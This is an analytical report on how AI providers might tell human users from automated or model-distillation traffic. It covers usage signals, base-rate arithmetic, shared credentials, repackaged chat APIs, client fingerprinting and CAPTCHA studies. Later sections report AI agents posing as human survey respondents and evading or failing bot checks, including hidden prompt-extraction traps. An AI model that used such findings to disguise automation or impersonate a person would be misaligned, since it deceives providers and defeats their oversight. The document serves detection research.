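A quota affects only the accounts that reach it. To find automation at lower levels of use, a provider has to look for patterns in the usage records. It can examine an account's request volume, the gaps between requests, how many requests overlap, the times of day it is active, how often its prompts repeat, how much it uses relative to its subscription price, and how soon after it is opened it reaches its limit. An advisory from US agencies recommends some of these signals. Each signal also has innocent explanations, which determine how useful it is.

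### Volume and reading speed

To measure volume, the provider adds up an account's requests or tokens over an hour, a day or a month and compares the total with a fixed threshold, the account's past totals or those of similar accounts. High volume can be a sign of bulk collection or a stolen key, but it is also normal for the provider's largest customers. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examined three separate hours of traffic on Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. The ten largest accounts generated between 77 and 87 per cent of the traffic in each hour, and one account sent 410,049 requests in an hour, or about 114 a second. Khilar classes accounts that send more than 2,000 requests an hour as platforms. These presumably serve many users of their own, and a high threshold would flag them first.

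Reading speed offers a less arbitrary threshold. If one person reads every answer in full, the account can't use output faster than that person reads. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, the average is about 320 tokens a minute. Dividing an account's output tokens per minute by 320 gives the number of people it would take to read them.

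Anthropic's old limit for Opus on its lowest tier, 8,000 output tokens a minute, is 25 times the average adult's reading speed, or 20 to 34 times across the range for most adults. The current limit for Opus 5.5 is 400,000 tokens a minute, enough text for 1,250 people reading at the average speed. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 share a limit of 100,000 on the same tier, enough for about 310 people.

An account on the Start tier can far exceed a human reader's pace for a few minutes, but not by much over a whole month. A person who read for 16 hours a day would get through about 9.2 million tokens in 30 days. The tier's $500 cap buys at most 20 million output tokens from Opus 5, enough for about two such readers. On the Scale tier, the $200,000 cap would buy enough for about 870.

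The test fails for organisations because it assumes one reader per account. At its output limit on the Start tier, the tutoring company with 10,000 pupils can receive 667 replies a minute, each with 250 tokens of visible text. About 520 pupils reading at once could keep up, which is plausible for a company of that size. The provider would need to know how many people use the account, which customers don't have to disclose.

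People also skim. Brysbaert cites the reading researcher Ronald Carver's estimates that people skim at 450 words a minute and scan for particular words at 650, although Brysbaert finds evidence only for a distinction between reading and scanning. At the scanning rate, about nine people could get through 8,000 tokens a minute, compared with 25 at normal reading speed. Some answers aren't read at all. A developer who asks for a 3,000-token program may run it immediately, although reading it would take more than nine minutes.

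Hidden reasoning inflates the result further. A pupil's reply uses 600 output tokens, which the test counts as nearly two minutes of reading. But 350 of those tokens are reasoning, and the remaining 250 take about 47 seconds to read. The provider can correct this error from individual records, but not from usage totals.

A slow program easily passes the test. A script that collects one 600-token answer every five minutes uses 120 tokens a minute, well below a reader's pace, but collects 8,640 answers in 30 days.

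### Gaps between requests

The provider measures the gaps between an account's requests by subtracting the time of each request from the time of the next. The median gap shows the account's usual pace. The ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean shows how irregular they are. A script that sends a request every 15 minutes has a ratio of 0, and requests that arrive independently at random have a ratio of about 1. A person who sends a few messages and then leaves for an hour might have gaps of 30, 40, 50 and 3,480 seconds. These also average 15 minutes, but their ratio is about 1.7.

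If the record includes the time each answer finished, the provider can also measure the pause before the next request. A person needs time to read and type. In one of Khilar's experiments, simulated users paused for a median of 74 seconds, a figure drawn from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A script that needs only the answer can send its next request almost immediately, and so can a coding agent that returns a tool's output to its own model, even when a developer is watching it work.

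Mehta and Deshkumar looked for short gaps on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. They compared the 99 jobs posted through programmatic channels (API keys and the connector for agents) with the 204 posted through the website, all from about two weeks in February 2026.

| Gap between consecutive posts | Programmatic channels | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 240 seconds | 2,021 seconds |
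| Under one minute | 42% | 17% |
| Under five minutes | 54% | 28% |

The gaps between posts were measured across each channel, so consecutive posts could come from different accounts. The programmatic channels were also disproportionately busy during the site's first three days, and posts crowded into a short period have shorter gaps whoever sends them. The figures for individual accounts are therefore better evidence. The busiest programmatic account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and the next four had medians between 43 and 112 seconds.

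Mehta and Deshkumar consider such rates inconsistent with typical manual posting, though they did not time people posting by hand. They also looked for reused job titles and for web addresses that would send a worker's results back to software. One automated service's posts listed a results address that refers only to the computer it is running on, which would be useless to a human employer reading the post elsewhere. Each of the five busiest programmatic accounts showed at least two of the three signs.

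This is good evidence that software helped to post the jobs. But Mehta and Deshkumar caution that a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an autonomous AI was responsible, because a person may be supervising the agent that uses the connector. One account used the name "Cursor Agent" and posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human operator even in that case.

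### Simultaneous requests

A request is in progress from the moment it arrives until its answer finishes. The provider can count how many of an account's requests are in progress at once, or estimate the average from a formula known as Little's law:

average number in progress = requests per second × average duration in seconds

Khilar's median answer on Chutes took between 7.4 and 7.9 seconds. If the busiest account's answers took about 7.5 seconds on average, it had roughly 850 requests in progress at any time.

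The same formula can estimate how many copies of a program share the work. Suppose each copy waits three seconds for an answer, then pauses for one second before sending another request. Each copy then sends one request every four seconds, so an account that sends two requests a second needs eight copies.

A person usually has one request in progress per chat window, so someone with three windows open could have three. Eight at once would be strange for a lone chat user but normal for an agent that sends several subtasks together. If the tutoring company's replies took six seconds each, 667 replies a minute would mean about 67 in progress. Overlapping requests are therefore most useful as a sign of automation on accounts that the provider already knows belong to one person.

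Khilar also tested an active method. For each answer, the provider secretly decides at random, as if by coin toss, whether to delay the end by 150 milliseconds. If requests on the same key tend to arrive later after delayed answers than after undelayed ones, software is probably waiting for each answer to finish before it continues. The delay hardly affects a person, because the text has already appeared on the screen.

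Khilar tested this on a small model with simulated users. For keys that each served a single program, the effect was between 30 and 44 standard deviations from chance. Legitimate batch jobs, which work through a list of tasks one at a time, also reached 30 standard deviations, so the method clearly detects automation but can't identify its purpose. It would also miss a program that sends requests on a schedule without waiting for answers.

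Khilar shows mathematically that better analysis of the timestamps can't solve this problem, because a program that collects answers for distillation can send its requests with exactly the same timing as an honest batch job. A timing test that flags at most 1 per cent of such honest jobs will then catch at most 1 per cent of the matching distillation programs.

### Activity around the clock

People sleep, so an account that one person uses by hand should have a long gap between requests in most 24-hour periods. The provider can measure the longest gap each day or count the hours that contain at least one request. Constant activity suggests a program, but a company with offices in London, New York and Singapore could have staff using the same account at nearly any hour.

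*Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP* (Hoetzlein, 2025) tested related rules on the web server of the Community Science Institute, which publishes data on water quality in New York State. The server recorded more than 150,000 page requests in 20 days. Hoetzlein's tool, Logrip, grouped the requests by network address and blocked any address that broke one of four rules. The table gives the tool's default thresholds and the estimated reduction in the server's workload as each rule was added.

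| Rule | Default threshold | Total reduction in workload |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Over 40 requests a minute, from an address that averages over 40 a day | 33% |
| Consecutive days | Over 5 days in a row, with over 4 hours of activity a day | 42% |
| Daily range | Over 6 hours of activity in a day | 51% |
| Daily total | Over 100 requests in a day | 54% |

Throttling alone left two thirds of the workload in place, because most of the traffic that looked automated stayed below ordinary rate limits. By measuring how long each address remained active, Hoetzlein caught some crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that a rate limit would have missed. The total reduction reached 94 per cent only when he also applied the rules to groups of neighbouring addresses.

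Logrip calculates the daily range by subtracting the first request's time from the last and then removing the largest gap. Someone who visits from 9 to 11 in the morning and from 8 to 10 in the evening has a span of 13 hours and a gap of nine, which leaves four hours. An office worker who uses a service from nine to six with an hour for lunch has a range of eight hours, which exceeds the six-hour threshold. Few people use a water-quality website throughout the working day, but many use an AI model that way, so an AI provider that copied the threshold would flag a large number of ordinary customers.

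Some of the crawlers were also active for shorter periods. Hoetzlein found one pattern that lasted about three hours a day and shifted from day to day, and another that lasted between eight and 12 hours. Inactivity at night is therefore weak evidence that a person is using an account.

Hoetzlein had no verified list of human visitors and so couldn't calculate a false positive rate. From plots of the log, Hoetzlein estimated that 80 to 95 per cent of the traffic came from AI crawlers and other bots. The 94 per cent reduction is within that range but doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because both depend on the same judgement about which patterns look mechanical.

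### Repeated prompts

The provider looks for a prompt template by comparing the wording of an account's requests. Mehta and Deshkumar did this with job titles, using a standard text-matching function that doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two titles. Two 40-character titles with 30 matching characters score 60/80, or 0.75. They grouped titles that scored above 0.7 and found 55 groups of near-duplicates.

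When the text isn't available, input lengths offer a weaker clue. A template with 500 fixed tokens and 20 to 40 variable ones always produces inputs of 520 to 540 tokens. In an ordinary conversation, the application usually resends the earlier messages, so the input grows with each turn. But a translation tool or a customer-service form can also produce thousands of separate requests of similar length.

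Repeated wording has innocent causes too. The tutoring company's requests all open with the same 10,000 tokens, so they would look nearly identical in a simple comparison. The provider would have to compare only the pupils' questions, and even those might be similar when a class is working through the same exercise.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare the subjects of many prompts at once instead of looking for repeated words. Their detector converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how far a batch of 1,500 prompts differs from batches of normal traffic, and flags the batch if that difference is larger than 95 per cent of the differences between normal batches. They tested it on 14 pairings of normal prompts with prompts designed to copy a model.

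The detector caught every batch that consisted entirely of copying prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of normal batches. When only 5 per cent of a batch came from an attacker, it caught 59 per cent. The results are strong, but the method needs the text of the prompts. In each pairing, the normal batches used to measure false positives came from the same collection as the normal traffic used for comparison. The 0.3 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the detector would flag an honest customer with unusual interests, such as a company whose pupils ask only about photosynthesis.

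### Subscription value and new accounts

A provider can divide what a subscriber's usage would have cost through the API by the flat subscription fee. Suppose a subscriber on a $20 monthly plan receives 4 million output tokens in a month from a model that costs $25 per million through the API. That usage would have cost $100, five times the fee. A high ratio may mean that someone has connected software to a chat subscription or that many people share the account.

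A high ratio may also indicate an enthusiastic customer. A developer who uses the full weekly allowance for Anthropic's coding agent has received only what the plan offers. The allowance limits how high the ratio can go, so all subscribers who reach it on a given plan will look much the same. The ratio doesn't exist for API customers who pay by the token.

A provider can measure how soon a new account gets its first refusal, or how much of its limit it uses on the first day. Most people try a few prompts before building anything. An operator who opens an account to collect answers already has the prompts and software, and may expect the provider to close the account soon, so they may use it heavily from the start. But a company moving an established product from another provider also arrives with finished software and all its existing users.

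The meaning of this signal depends on how high the limit is. The tutoring company would have reached the old limit of 8,000 output tokens a minute with just over 13 replies a minute, but it now needs 667 to reach the limit. Anthropic's lower starting limits for some new customers reduce what a dishonest newcomer can take, but a larger number of honest newcomers will also reach their limits.

### How many flags would be right

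Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if offenders are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break its rules by collecting answers for distillation. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these offenders flags 900. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest accounts. Of the 10,890 accounts flagged, only about 8 per cent are offenders.

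| False positive rate | Offenders flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If a fraction *p* of accounts are offenders, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When offenders are this rare, the false positive rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does. Catching all 1,000 offenders instead of 900 would only raise the share in the first row from 8 to 9 per cent.

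Classifiers that read prompts may be able to achieve a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Khilar cites a provider's claim that its content classifiers have a rate below that. Usage signals are likely to do worse because they detect automation, and many honest accounts are automated. If 20 per cent of the honest accounts in this example were automated, a perfect detector of automation would flag 199,800 of them along with the 1,000 offenders, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

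Combining signals helps if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are offenders, and two signals each catch 90 per cent of offenders and wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest accounts. If the signals are independent and the provider acts only when both appear, it catches 810 offenders and flags about 100 honest accounts, so 89 per cent of flags are right. But an honest overnight job can have high volume, short gaps and activity around the clock for the same reason. If half the honest accounts flagged by one signal also trigger the other, the provider flags 4,995 honest accounts, and the share of correct flags falls to 14 per cent.

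Repeated testing produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.3 per cent applies to each batch of 1,500 prompts. If the tutoring company's pupils send 200,000 questions a month, they fill 133 batches. Even if those questions resembled normal traffic and the errors were independent, the company would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a month. A provider could require several flagged batches before acting, but would then take longer to catch a real offender.

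The detection rates in this example are assumptions because none of these studies measured how often usage records alone lead a provider to flag an honest account. Khilar's study comes closest, since it uses only the start and finish times of requests. But its main results concern groups of accounts, and the Chutes records don't identify which accounts belonged to people, honest programs or distillation campaigns. Khilar recommends that providers seek confirmation from another kind of evidence before acting on an alarm based on timing alone.

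## Why usage records cannot tell a person from a program

High volume and short gaps can show that software probably sent an account's requests. Nothing in a usage record can confirm that a person did. The argument has three premises:

1. A usage record identifies the credential that the provider charged, such as an API key or a login, but not who or what used it.
2. A person and a program can use the same credential.
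3. The rest of the record (the model, the token counts and the times) can also be the same for both.

A person and a program can leave identical usage records, and when they do, no analysis of the records alone can tell them apart. Suppose 100 accounts have identical records, and people use 60 of them while programs use 40. A provider that flags all 100 is wrong about 60 people, and one that flags none misses 40 programs. A more sophisticated rule can't reliably make fewer than 40 mistakes, because the records are the same for both groups.

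Some programs can't pass for a person. The account on Chutes that sent 114 requests a second, for example, clearly didn't belong to one person typing. The hard cases are programs that work at a human pace and people whose usage resembles a program's.

### Credentials that people and programs share

A record can show that software sent a request if the customer gives the software its own credential. AWS recommends this for agents that act on its cloud. Its guidance lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a common mistake, because nobody can then distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

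A platform can also label requests to help separate agents from people. Agents often reach other software through connectors called MCP servers. On the servers it manages, AWS attaches two labels to each request, one showing that it came through an MCP server and one identifying the server. The service sets these labels, so callers can't forge them. According to AWS, customers who run their own servers have to add a label themselves and trust that nobody has altered the server's code. The server uses the customer's own AWS credentials, so an agent's unlabelled action would look like the customer's. Even a label shows only the route a request took, and a person may have approved the request.

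Without such arrangements, a person and a program often use the same credential. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes two ways to sign in to Codex, the company's coding agent: a ChatGPT login, which draws on a subscription, and an API key, which OpenAI bills by the token. A developer at a keyboard can use either. OpenAI recommends the key for scheduled jobs but also supports some of them under a ChatGPT login.

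Anthropic also counts typed and scripted work against the same allowance on its Claude subscriptions. Developers can run Claude Code from a script with the command `claude -p`, or build agents with the Agent SDK toolkit. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that both draw on the subscription's ordinary limits when the developer signs in with a Claude plan.

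### A chat and an agent with the same token counts

Input grows with every request from both chat applications and agents, because a chat application resends the earlier conversation each time and an agent resends its instructions, its earlier actions and the results.

Suppose a person has a 20-turn conversation about an essay, and a coding agent takes 20 steps to repair a program. Both use the same model, without hidden reasoning.

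| | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First request (2,000 tokens) | 1,700 of instructions, 300 of question | 1,700 of instructions and tool descriptions, 300 of task |
| Model's output each time | 1,200-token answer | 1,200 tokens of code |
| Added before the next request | 300-token follow-up | 300 tokens of test results |
| Total input over 20 requests | 325,000 | 325,000 |
| Total output over 20 requests | 24,000 | 24,000 |

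Each request contains 1,500 more tokens than the one before, because it includes the model's last output and 300 tokens of new material. The second request has 3,500 tokens, the third has 5,000, and the twentieth has 30,500. If the first request has *a* tokens and each later one adds *d*, the total input for *n* requests is

*na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

With these figures, the total is 40,000 + 285,000 = 325,000 tokens. The chat and the agent have matching individual requests and matching totals, so splitting the usage by request would not tell them apart.

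The person wrote about 4,500 words, which account for only 6,000 of the 325,000 input tokens. The chat used 13.5 input tokens for every output token, a ratio that might lead an investigator to suspect an agent that was repeatedly rereading its own work. Total input also rises faster than the number of turns. A 40-turn chat at the same rate would use 1.25 million input tokens, nearly four times as many as the 20-turn chat.

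The charges match too. At the prices assumed earlier for the pupil's question, each session costs about $2.23 without caching. If every request reads the previous request's input from the cache, 294,500 input tokens are cached and 30,500 are fresh, and each session costs about $0.90. This assumes that writing to the cache costs the same as fresh input.

These figures were chosen to match, so they show that a chat and an agent can have the same counts, but not how often this happens. Many agents are easier to recognise because they take hundreds of steps or read tool results far longer than anything a person would paste into a chat.

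### What timing adds

The times of individual requests would often distinguish the two sessions. If the agent's tests take five seconds, it waits a total of 95 seconds between its 20 requests. A person who pauses for 74 seconds each time, the median in Khilar's simulation, waits more than 23 minutes. Reading each answer in full would take nearly four minutes, not counting the time to type a reply.

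A five-second gap is good evidence of software, because hardly anyone could read 900 words and write another 225 in that time. A 74-second gap could come from a person or from an agent whose tests take 74 seconds. If an agent waits for a developer to approve each step, the gaps include the developer's pauses, even though a model writes every request after the first.

Timing is also less useful when many people share a key. If 100 pupils each send a question every 74 seconds, the provider receives one every 0.74 seconds on average. The provider would have to separate the conversations before it could measure any pupil's pauses.

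Even when a usage record gives only totals and omits the time of each request, its cache counts can hint at the gaps between requests. If a person takes more than five minutes to reply, text in Anthropic's five-minute cache may expire, so fewer tokens come from the cache on the next request. An agent that waits six minutes for a test to finish would cause the same drop.

### Hard cases

The tutoring company's 10,000 pupils share a single key. Most type their own questions, but some might use scripts. Suppose one pupil's script collects an answer every five minutes, or 8,640 in 30 days. If the pupils normally ask 200,000 questions a month, the script raises the company's total by about 4 per cent. The provider could easily mistake that for ordinary growth, but the company can see that one pupil has asked 432 times as many questions as the average.

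Organisations create the same difficulty when they install a shared gateway, a server that passes many users' requests to model providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the gateway new-api had about 49,200 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and one-api had about 37,100. Stars are like bookmarks, so they indicate interest in the software but not how many people send requests through it.

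A developer who starts an agent and goes home writes only the first request. The usage records would be exactly the same if she had stayed to watch without intervening, because no field shows when she left.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, so Anthropic can hold a subscriber to its rules without proving that she was present. The subscriber's presence matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether someone read the answers or passed them straight to another model.

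A coding tool can also run unattended on a personal subscription. OpenAI recommends API keys for authenticating automation, but it also explains how trusted private systems can run scheduled jobs under a person's own Codex account. These jobs reuse the person's login, which Codex renews when necessary. A developer who runs ten coding sessions by day and has a script run an eleventh at night could have the same daily total as one who runs all eleven by hand.

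OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes tokens that let scripts use Codex in Business and Enterprise workspaces without a browser login. Each token represents the user who created it. If OpenAI records the type of credential as well as the user's name, it can separate these jobs from ordinary logins. This method doesn't identify jobs that reuse the person's normal login.

A provider's assumptions fail most directly when a script uses a chat account. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access through "automated or non-human means" except with an API key or the company's explicit permission. But a script that sends 20 questions a day through a chat account uses no more than an ordinary subscriber. The login shows only that someone with the account's credentials signed in at some point.

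### Free chat services repackaged as APIs

The November 2026 study by Hou and colleagues shows how widely developers have written software for this last case. It covers projects that turn free chat products into makeshift APIs and excludes those that rely only on paid subscriptions, official API keys or models on the user's own computer.

Two researchers first classified 100 projects by hand, and 76 qualified. They then ran 24 searches on GitHub and found 5,181 separate projects. After removing lists and tutorials, they screened the remaining 5,032 in stages. They used OpenAI's Codex to trace how each promising project passed a request to a chat service and returned the answer, and they checked the provider's documentation for free access. This left 510 projects, 507 of which passed manual review. After adding the original group and removing duplicates, they had 513 projects.

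The manual review suggests that the list is accurate but incomplete. The researchers also checked 100 of the excluded repositories and found two that should have qualified. At that rate, they would have missed about 90 projects among the roughly 4,500 exclusions, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The 513 projects contained 1,588 distinct paths from an incoming request to one of 64 services and back. Among the web services, DeepSeek's web chat was the most common, with support in 105 projects, followed by Gemini with 86, Qwen with 57 and ChatGPT with 37. On 304 paths, the software could choose among several accounts. Developers created 477 of the projects in 2026, including 253 between August and October.

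The large amount of new code in these figures does not necessarily mean that the code was widely used. The median project had one star, while the ten most popular had 89 per cent of all stars. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month they were created, 110 had no further changes in that time. The study also covered only public code on GitHub.

Several users of a repackaged service can share one chat account, and the provider counts all their requests against that account's allowance. The account's usage records may then combine requests from a student typing questions, a translation script and another company's agent.

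Most providers prohibit at least part of this arrangement. Hou and colleagues found terms for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of these explicitly banned at least one of the practices below. The table also counts restrictions that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a ban on commercial resale.

| Practice | Services that restrict it |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 of 62 |
| Passing the service on to others | 50 of 62 |
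| Getting round usage limits | 49 of 62 |
| Sharing an account | 48 of 62 |
| Using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free offers | 35 of 62 |

Of the 12 services whose terms didn't mention redistribution, 11 prohibited at least one of the other practices, so such terms can still rule out a repackaged service. But an account that breaks these terms can leave the same usage records as one that follows them. The terms therefore give a provider grounds to act against the account but don't help the provider find it.

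### Rules for subscriptions and API keys

Providers try to reduce the confusion by directing people and programs to different credentials. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other applications. Developers who build products with Claude should use API keys, and may not send their users' requests through subscription accounts. Anthropic assumes "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK in its advertised subscription limits.

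Anthropic requires companies that include Claude Code in a product to have each user sign in with their own subscription, key or cloud credential. This keeps thousands of users from being recorded under one account, but it doesn't reveal which of them run scripts.

Anthropic has had trouble deciding what subscribers may automate. In February 2026, it changed its documentation to prohibit using subscription logins in any other product, tool or service. According to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, developers protested, and the company replied that nothing was changing.

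The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that in early April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance with outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents. They could still use these tools by buying extra usage or an API key. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had limited capacity and that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The company offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee, or a full refund.

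Anthropic then planned to separate automated use of its own tools from interactive use. Its *法律和合規*, the Chinese edition of its legal page, announced that from 15 June the Agent SDK and `claude -p` would draw on a monthly credit instead of the limits for interactive use. The change would have metered much of the scripted work on subscriptions separately, but Anthropic paused it on 15 June.

Anthropic's monthly API credits, added in October, give subscribers an optional way to separate automated use from interactive use. According to *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, subscribers to the two Max plans can claim $100 or $200 a month for use with an API key. At the prices assumed above, $100 would pay for about 45 of the 20-step agent sessions without caching. The credits don't cover interactive Claude Code, so usage charged to them is somewhat more likely to be automated. But they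 also cover prompts typed by hand in the playground, and everyone with a key in the linked organisation draws on the same balance. Subscribers can also keep running scripts on their ordinary plan limits.

Developers object that the restrictions favour Anthropic's own software. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and later joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed product before shutting out open-source competitors. Cherny replied that the decision was more about engineering constraints, and that he had personally submitted changes to make OpenClaw use the cache more efficiently, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026).

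The arithmetic partly supports Cherny's explanation. The 20-step session costs two and a half times as much without caching, so a tool that uses the cache poorly could be expensive to support on a flat fee. That would justify charging more for inefficient tools, but it doesn't explain why an outside tool that uses the cache well should lose the plan's normal allowance.

The rules have also been hard for customers to follow. Anthropic's notice of 15 June listed third-party apps among the uses that still drew on subscription limits, which is difficult to reconcile with the April announcement. Three weeks later, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in Pi, another coding agent, that Anthropic would bill such usage by the token. The blogger preferred the interface of a rival tool, OpenCode, and complained that a Claude subscription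 saved no money outside Anthropic's own products.

Under the billing described in that warning, a developer who types every request into an outside tool pays by the token, while a colleague who schedules `claude -p` to run overnight, with nobody at the keyboard, can use the flat-rate subscription. Anthropic's rules therefore distinguish requests by which company's software sends them, which doesn't show whether a person wrote them.

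## Identifying the calling software by other means

People and programs can leave identical usage records, so a provider that wants to tell them apart needs other evidence. It can examine the client fingerprint, set a test meant to admit only people, or ask the software to prove its identity. This evidence bears on three questions that people often confuse, though their answers can vary independently: which program connected, whether a model wrote the request, and whether a person is responsible for it.

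| What happens | Program that connects | Did a model write the request? | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil types a question | Chrome | No | The pupil, at the keyboard |
| A pupil pastes in a chatbot's draft | Chrome | Yes | The pupil, at the keyboard |
| A browser agent types a question | Chrome, with an agent extension | Yes | The agent's owner, perhaps away from the screen |
| A script sends the day's invoices | A Python library | No | Whoever scheduled the script |

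### Client fingerprints

A website can collect a fingerprint in several layers, starting with the network address, whose owner it can look up. An address in a data centre suggests a server, while one on a home connection suggests a household. But some operators rent residential proxies, which route their traffic through home connections.

The second network trait comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Before encryption starts, the client sends a Client Hello message that lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Different software produces different lists, and a tool called JA4 condenses each list into a short code that sites can compare.

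The site can also read the request's headers, including the User-Agent, a line that is meant to identify the software, though any program can send any name. If the visitor uses a browser, the site can run JavaScript in it to read traits such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores. It can then compare these with the headers to detect false information.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single request identifies a visitor. They sent 12 tools to test websites: three simple download tools such as cURL, three browser-scripting frameworks, and six language-model agents. They also visited the sites by hand. The data cover 1,383 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the fingerprints, used it to identify the tool behind each of the rest, and averaged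 the results over ten random splits.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Network address and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser traits and headers | 93.1% |
| All layers | 99.3% |

The network layers did poorly because an agent on its owner's computer uses the owner's IP address and often the owner's browser. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the browser, had the same TLS fingerprints as Chrome used by a person.

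Cloud agents were generally easier to recognise. ChatGPT Agent had its own TLS fingerprint, a fixed screen size of 1280 by 960 and 13 processor cores. But another cloud agent, BrowserUse, connected through 35 networks, and a reputation service classed only 2 per cent of its addresses as belonging to data centres. Attempts at disguise sometimes made agents easier to recognise. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for example, reported a notification permission of "default", which is not a standard value.

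The 99.3 per cent figure applies to a narrow set of visitors. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, and the classifier did not cover the download tools. Because the data were split at random, visits by the same tools on the same machines could appear in both training and testing. The result therefore shows that the classifier can identify set-ups from its training data, but it does not give a false positive rate for the public, whose computers and browsers vary far more.

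*FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) found browser traits less useful when several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished seven browsing agents from people and from one another. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven. Behaviour takes longer to collect than a fingerprint because the site has to watch a visit instead of examining one request.

Even a correct match identifies only the program that connected. Several of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested control the browser through Playwright, a framework that programmers also use for ordinary scripts. Detecting Playwright therefore doesn't establish whether a programmer or a model wrote the text it enters.

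### Tests meant to admit only people

A CAPTCHA is a test that its designers expect people to pass and programs to fail, such as reading distorted letters or picking out images. Newer versions often show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably human), using evidence such as cursor movements and browsing history. Proof-of-work systems such as Anubis instead make the visitor's computer solve a calculation. The extra computation adds up for a visitor loading thousands of pages, but a program can do the calculation as well as a person's browser can.

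Fayolle and colleagues tested seven individual defences and two combinations. OpenClaw passed all nine with either of two Claude models. Claude for Chrome passed all nine with Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it found the button in Prosopo's CAPTCHA and failed to click it. Ordinary browser scripts passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Anubis, but Prosopo's CAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Turnstile stopped them. Cloudflare's free bot blocking let even cURL through, probably because the requests came from university addresses with good reputations.

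Passing a CAPTCHA is also weak evidence that a person is sending the requests. Bot operators can pay workers to solve the test, then have a program send everything that follows.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent configurations through an online survey about attitudes to AI, 40 times each. They told the agents to pose as a person of a given age and gender, type all their answers, and ignore embedded commands. The survey had 18 detection checks: 16 were pass or fail, and two measured time. The table shows how often the six most informative checks caught each agent.

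| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Duck picture | Hidden tick box | Admitted using AI | Tried to paste | Clipped instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 8% | 8% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 | 30% | 8% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 10% | 43% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 23% | 95% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
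| Browser Use | 100% | 25% | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity Comet | 0% | 18% | 15% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT Agent | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 100% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 360 runs | 34% | 14% | 59% | 6% | 22% | 56% |

The first five configurations paired the named model with Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension; the other four were commercial products. The duck picture resembled the famous duck-rabbit illusion but showed only a duck, and an agent failed if it called the picture an illusion. The tick box was transparent, so a person couldn't see it. The clipped instruction, to name mango as a favourite ice cream flavour, was inside a box too small to display it.

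Logging right-clicks and hiding an instruction in near-white text caught one run each. The remaining eight checks caught none: Cloudflare, checks for attempts to copy, drag or drop text, an instruction placed off the screen, and three hidden requests for the agent to reveal its prompt.

The hidden tick box caught every agent at least once, but no single check caught all nine reliably. Three checks together would have caught every run. The clipped instruction caught the five Nanobrowser configurations, paste logging caught Comet and GPT Agent, and reCAPTCHA caught Browser Use and Manus. However, this combination was chosen after seeing the results, and the next version of any agent might evade it. It could also flag people, since they paste text into forms too. Rilla and colleagues surveyed 3,242 people but didn't report how often they failed the checks, so the combination's false positive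 rate is unknown.

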